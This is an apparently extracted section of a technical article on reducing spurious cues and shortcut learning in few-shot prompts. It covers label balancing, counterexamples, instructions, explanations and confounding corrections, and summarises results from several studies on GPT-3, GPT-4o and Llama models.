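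The prompt is a convenient place to intervene because the user controls it and can read every demonstration, whereas the training data of most commercial models are not public. An edit takes minutes, requires no access to the weights, and can be undone by restoring the old text. Edits can also differ between tasks. For example, a user may need the model to ignore subject matter when sorting reviews by opinion, but use it when sorting them by subject.

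Retraining can weaken a cue in many prompts at once, but it has side effects. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without a cue, such as the hint "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often and lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on test questions without hints. But hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

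The improvement also depended on the hint's position. Every hint in the training data came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. The improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of cue, including misleading demonstrations. Editing the prompt requires no training, but each added demonstration or explanation lengthens every request.

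### What each change acts on

| Change | What it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each label | Pull of the majority label | No label is more frequent in the prompt |
| Cue spread evenly over the labels | Acquired shortcut | The cue stops predicting the label |
| Counterexamples | Acquired shortcut and feature bias | Some demonstrations contradict the cue |
| Order | Preference for recent labels | Averaging over several orders cancels much of it |
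| Format | Label prior, and cues in the layout | A uniform layout leaves fewer cues |
| Label words | Label prior and feature bias | The words themselves suggest a rule |
| Instruction | Feature bias | The prompt states the rule once |
| Explanations | Feature bias | Every demonstration states the rule |

The flower prompt shows how little editing a balanced cue can take. Moving the flowers from the second positive review to the first negative one breaks their link with "positive":

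| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| positive | A superb lead performance, and flowers fill the final scene. | A superb lead performance, and flowers fill the final scene. |
| negative | A dull script and wooden acting. | A dull script, wooden acting and flowers on the table. |
| positive | Warm and funny throughout, with flowers in every room. | Warm and funny throughout. |
| negative | Two hours I will never get back. | Two hours I will never get back. |

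A rule that treats flowers as "positive" and their absence as "negative" fits all four demonstrations before the edit but only two after it. With the 10% label noise of the earlier Bayesian example, each of the two edited reviews multiplies the odds for the opinion rule by 9, so together they multiply them by 81. If the two rules are equally likely at first, the edit lowers the probability that the model calls the negative test review "positive" from 50% to 11%. If training favours the flower rule by 20 to 1, the probability falls from 86% to 26%.

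The edited negative review is the more useful of the two because a model might follow a narrower rule, answering "positive" when it sees flowers and judging by opinion otherwise. "Warm and funny throughout" fits that rule, and only a negative review with flowers contradicts it. Counterexamples should therefore pair the cue with a different label from the one it suggests.

The original prompt also has two less obvious cues. Both positive reviews contain a comma and have at least nine words, while the negative ones have no comma and at most seven words. The test review resembles the positive reviews in both respects. The edit happens to fix these cues too, because the phrase about flowers added a comma and several words. With real reviews, one edit seldom fixes several cues at once. Covering every combination of two labels and three yes-or-no cues takes 16 demonstrations, and with five cues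 it takes 64.

Reordering the demonstrations changes which label benefits from the model's preference for recent labels. That preference contributed to the wide swings in accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found when they reordered four demonstrations. A user can run several orders with different final labels and average the log-odds, which takes one request per order. Reordering leaves the link between cue and label intact, since flowers still appear with the same label in every order.

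A new template shifts the label prior but may leave a shortcut in place. Tang and colleagues' trigger worked in all four templates they tried. Changing the format helps more when the shortcut depends on formatting. For example, putting all text in lower case removes any link between capital letters and a label. The user has to change the test inputs in the same way, so this works only for features that the task doesn't need.

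### How far GPT-3 could be steered

Si and colleagues compared four of these changes on prompts in which either of two features predicted every label. The unchanged prompt used "1" and "0" as labels and gave no instruction. The first change replaced these labels with words that named one feature, such as "short" and "long", and the second added an instruction to use that feature. The third added a fixed sentence after each text to explain its label, for instance by pointing out that the review ended with an exclamation mark. The fourth replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with examples in which the other feature predicted the wrong label.

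The first row below gives the percentage of test answers that followed the target feature when the two features disagreed. The other rows give the change in percentage points. The base model is davinci, and the tuned model is text-davinci-002. "Intended" means the dataset's label, such as entailment, and "rival" means the alternative feature, such as length.

| Change | Base, towards intended | Tuned, towards intended | Base, towards rival | Tuned, towards rival |
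|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The base and tuned models differed most in how they responded to instructions. Instructions barely helped the base model, and those that pointed to the rival feature made it slightly worse. The tuned model had learned to follow instructions, and a single instruction at the top of the prompt helped it more than eight counterexamples did. Label words and explanations also moved the tuned model further towards the rival feature than counterexamples did, which suggests that it didn't fully use the evidence in its demonstrations.

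Gains were smaller for the intended feature, which is usually the one that someone suppressing a shortcut wants the model to use. The best average was 71.3% for the tuned model, with an instruction, and 53.9% for the base model, with explanations. These averages exclude sentiment, which both models already preferred.

The averages hide large differences between features. In the entailment task, the rival features included the text's genre and several surface features. The table gives the percentage of text-davinci-002's answers that followed each feature when the prompt steered the model towards it.

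| Rival feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Government or telephone | 39.5 | 97.7 | 80.8 | 91.3 | 85.4 |
| Length | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Negation | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Shared words | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

Every change made the model follow genre most of the time. None worked reliably for length or shared words, and naming length in the labels made the model follow it less. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning are hard to steer under all conditions. Explanations that pointed to shared words lowered the base model's use of them from 69.5% to 50.0%, the level of random guessing.

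### Why strong preferences resisted

Si and colleagues found that the changes worked best when the model already leaned towards the target feature or had no clear preference. This is partly because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage less when it starts near 0% or 100%. Label words raised the figure for punctuation only from 0.9% to 3.4%, but that is a shift of about 1.35 in log-odds, enough to take another feature from 30.5% to 63%. A strong starting preference can therefore almost completely hide a sizeable effect of the prompt.

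Scale can't explain everything, since label words about subject matter produced a shift of about 7.8. The model may hardly have had a punctuation rule to choose, as the earlier results with counterexamples suggested.

Limited ability can also look like a bias that persists despite changes to the prompt. The length feature in the entailment task depends on whether the second sentence is longer than the first, and a model that compares lengths poorly will fail to follow this rule however clearly the prompt states it. Testing the model on length with no competing feature would help to distinguish limited ability from bias.

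Si and colleagues applied each change separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would overcome a stronger preference. For the flower prompt, a user could add the instruction "Judge the reviewer's opinion of the film, whatever the film shows" and explain the second label with "The reviewer dislikes the script and the acting." Both additions support the same rule as the balanced demonstrations. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) also starts from the observation that a plain statement can separate the intended rule from a misleading one when a few examples can't, but it builds the statement into training rather than the prompt.

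### Explanations in later models

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested explanations on GPT-4o, two Gemini models, Phi-4 and a small DeepSeek model. Each prompt had eight demonstrations. In the simpler version, GPT-4o had written a reason for each correct label. In the fuller version, it had written an argument for every possible label, and the correct label followed. For a test input x, the model wrote its own arguments r_1 to r_L, one for each of the L labels, and then chose

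answer = the label y with the highest p(y | r_1, …, r_L, x)

Most of the demonstrations came from two ordinary datasets, SNLI (entailment) and QQP (paraphrase). The test data differed from the demonstrations in ways designed to mislead a model. In HANS, shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence entails another. In PAWS, two sentences have nearly the same words but may differ in meaning. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

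| Demonstrations | Average of eight shifted datasets | HANS | PAWS | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.3 | 88.1 | 65.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |
| Reason for the correct label | 74.5 | 86.4 | 63.8 | 90.0 | 82.8 |
| Argument for every label | 77.2 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 90.3 | 78.9 |

Arguing for every label raised average accuracy on shifted data by nearly 5 points but lowered accuracy on QQP by about the same amount. Explaining only the correct label made GPT-4o slightly worse on HANS and PAWS, the datasets closest to the shared-word shortcut. Arguing for every label gave a small gain on HANS, well within the variation between random seeds. For each of the five models, it beat both alternatives on at least six of the eight shifted datasets.

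Honda and Oka planted no cue in the demonstrations, so the gains could come from weakening an instinctive bias, an acquired shortcut or both. They could also come from the extra intermediate steps the model gets by writing several arguments before it answers. The fuller method helped the stronger models more, which the researchers attribute to the method's reliance on good reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all five models, and no known study has compared these prompt changes against a planted cue on the leading models of 2026.

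### Putting a length bias in and taking it out

Demonstrations can both cause and correct the same bias. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts of 16 demonstrations in which one label had the longest texts available and the other the shortest. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven two-label datasets. When they sorted the test texts into six groups by length, they found that accuracy fell on texts whose length didn't match that of their label's demonstrations.

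In Llama 3 8B, an average length difference of about three tokens between the two labels' texts was enough to produce some bias on HANS. The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and typically grew with more, up to 32, even though larger prompts had to include less extreme texts, which narrowed the length difference. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference.

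By contrast, Tang and colleagues' trigger generally did less harm as the prompt grew from two to eight demonstrations. The difference may arise because a fixed sentence can be recognised from one example, while a tendency towards longer texts shows only over several. Adding demonstrations from a biased source can therefore make a statistical cue like length more harmful.

To test the opposite direction, Schoch and Ji tuned Llama 3 and the smaller GPT-Neo on 200 examples with the same kind of length bias, then tried to correct the models with 16 demonstrations. In one version, the demonstrations reversed the pattern, so the label that had short texts in tuning now had long ones. In the other, they drew the demonstrations at random.

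The random demonstrations counteracted the bias. The opposite ones taught the models the reverse bias, whatever the tuning had taught them before.

This is hard to explain if the biases from tuning and from the prompt add together, because random demonstrations would then leave the tuned bias unchanged. The results fit better with competition between rules. In a random sample with no link between length and label, a length rule gets about half the labels wrong, so 16 demonstrations contain about eight counterexamples to it. If the demonstrations show the opposite pattern, a reversed length rule fits every one of them, just as the real task does, and the model can adopt it.

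Random selection tends to carry over shortcuts from the collection it draws from. If 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones are long, a random prompt of 16 will contain only about three counterexamples to the rule that long texts are positive and short ones negative. Choosing equal numbers of long and short texts for each label avoids this. The experiment also doesn't show whether demonstrations can undo a bias from pretraining as easily as one from 200 tuning examples.

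Length can also carry real information. Schoch and Ji mention lie detection and identifying the author of a text as examples. Balancing length in those tasks would remove a useful signal along with the bias.

### Correcting with a few unconfounded examples

A cue can also accompany an outcome because a hidden third factor affects both. A restaurant's location, for example, may influence both the text of its reviews and its number of visitors. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, study this problem for tasks with numerical answers. The true relation is

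y = w·x + ε

where x holds the input features, w their true effects and ε everything else that affects the outcome. The strength of the confounding for feature j is r_j = E[x_j ε], the average product of the feature and this remainder. It is zero if the two are independent. For a simplified transformer trained on confounded data, the researchers prove that the bias in its predictions grows in proportion to r_j.

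The DDbias correction needs a small set of examples without this confounding, for instance from a randomised trial. The user gives the model these examples twice. The first run produces the model's biased predictions ŷ. For the second run, the user replaces each answer y with the error y − ŷ, so the model learns from the prompt how its predictions go wrong. The implied correction is to add the predicted error to the first prediction.

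Suppose the true answer is always 2x but the model predicts 3x. For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the errors are −1, −2 and −3, from which the model can learn that the error is −x. For an input of 4, it first predicts 12, then predicts an error of −4, and adding the two gives the correct answer of 8. This correction depends on the input, so it can act on a misleading feature, whereas contextual calibration subtracts the same amount from every input's log-odds.

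*Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* mainly used simulated regression tasks. In two other tasks, a LLaMA model used Yelp reviews to predict popularity (about 0 to 100) and ratings (1 to 5). The table gives the average absolute error.

| Method | Popularity | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without correction | 23.8 | 0.46 |
| Better of two other causal methods | 21.2 | 0.24 |
| DDbias, 15 examples | 22.8 | 0.36 |
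| DDbias, 30 examples | 19.4 | 0.18 |
| DDbias, 60 examples | 16.7 | 0.16 |

With 15 examples, DDbias did worse than the better of the other methods on both tasks, so "a few" means about 30 here. The clean examples can be weakly confounded, but in simulations the method then needed 1.3 to 2.6 times as many to reach the same error.

None of these tasks was classification. A label such as "positive" has no numerical error to put in the second prompt, although a user with access to label probabilities might construct one. The choice of examples carries over to classification most directly. A user could toss a coin to decide whether to insert a mention of flowers into each review, which would make the cue independent of opinion, much as random sampling did for length in Schoch and Ji's experiment.

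### Finding a better prompt

Balanced, typical demonstrations protect against a cue, but they aren't always the most effective way to indicate a task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, searched every possible prompt for small models that predict sequences of coin flips. In one case, the model was trained on two kinds of coin, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 70% of the time. The task was to imitate the 70% coin. A natural prompt would have seven heads in ten flips, but the best prompt was all heads.

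Ten heads make a better prompt for the 70% coin than seven heads and three tails because they are stronger evidence against the alternative. The odds in favour of the 70% coin are about 276,000 to 1 after ten heads, compared with about 340 to 1 after seven heads and three tails. When training instead included coins of every bias equally often, the share of heads in the best prompt approached the coin's true share if the prompts and the sequences to predict were long enough. The best prompt therefore depends on the training data, which users of commercial models can't see.

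Using extreme demonstrations conflicts with the advice to balance them only if the exaggerated property might be spurious. An extreme prompt is suitable when the model must choose between two coins with known biases. In a prompt of reviews, choosing only extreme examples can exaggerate differences in length or subject matter as well as opinion, as Schoch and Ji's opposite-length prompts did with length.

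Trying many prompts on a small test set may not identify the best one. Wenliang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on film reviews, using prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to induce positive or negative reviews. They needed about 1,700 reviews for an even chance of identifying the best prompt, and with 250 the chance was very low. A prompt that comes close to the best may serve just as well, but a narrow win on a small test set is weak evidence of why a prompt works. Accuracy can also be misleading, since Guo and colleagues found that more accurate selections of demonstrations increased some gender gaps.

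### When another shortcut takes over

Apart from general edits, such as stating the task, all of these edits require the user to know the cue. The data alone can't identify it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that two causal explanations can produce identical training data yet imply different answers about which feature will remain reliable. The original flower prompt is a small example, since nothing in it favours opinion over flowers, commas or length.

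Correcting only the known shortcut can make a model rely more on others. Li and colleagues (2023) found this in trained image classifiers and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. Song and colleagues list whether it also happens in in-context learning as a question for future research.

In the Bayesian account, weakening one shortcut in a prompt could strengthen another. Suppose a model gives equal prior probability to three rules, based on opinion, flowers and length, and all three fit the demonstrations. The user then adds two counterexamples to the flower rule but leaves length perfectly linked to the label. With 10% label noise, the flower rule's probability falls from a third to under 1%, and the other two rise to nearly half each. The table gives the resulting chance that the model calls a negative review "positive".

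| Misleading features in the review | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers only | 37% | 10% |
| Length only | 37% | 50% |
| Both | 63% | 50% |

A test of the flower shortcut alone would show a large improvement, even though the model would do worse on long negative reviews without flowers. Whether overall accuracy rises depends on how common each kind of review is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests miss such losses because they check whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not whether it uses relevant features instead.

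A user can reduce the risk by testing several suspected cues separately, and by testing ordinary inputs to catch side effects such as GPT-4o's loss on QQP. With a hundred reviews per cue, the user would detect only large changes, since an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points at that sample size.

### When the prompt changes

These prompt edits leave the model unchanged. In Schoch and Ji's experiment, the tuned Llama model still had the length bias in its weights while random demonstrations kept it from affecting the answers. Deleting the demonstrations would bring the bias back, and replacing them might too. A label prior also remains in the model when a user chooses label words to offset it, and another task will need different words.

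This matters most for applications that assemble a new prompt for each request, for example by retrieving the stored demonstrations most similar to the input. Nobody inspects the demonstrations in each prompt, so the selection rule itself has to balance labels and known cues. Otherwise, when the input is a review that mentions flowers, the application may retrieve several other reviews that mention flowers, all with the same label.

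Changing the model can also undo the correction. For example, instructions to use the rival feature worked on text-davinci-002 but not on davinci. If a provider replaces the model, users therefore have to repeat the tests before relying on the old prompt.
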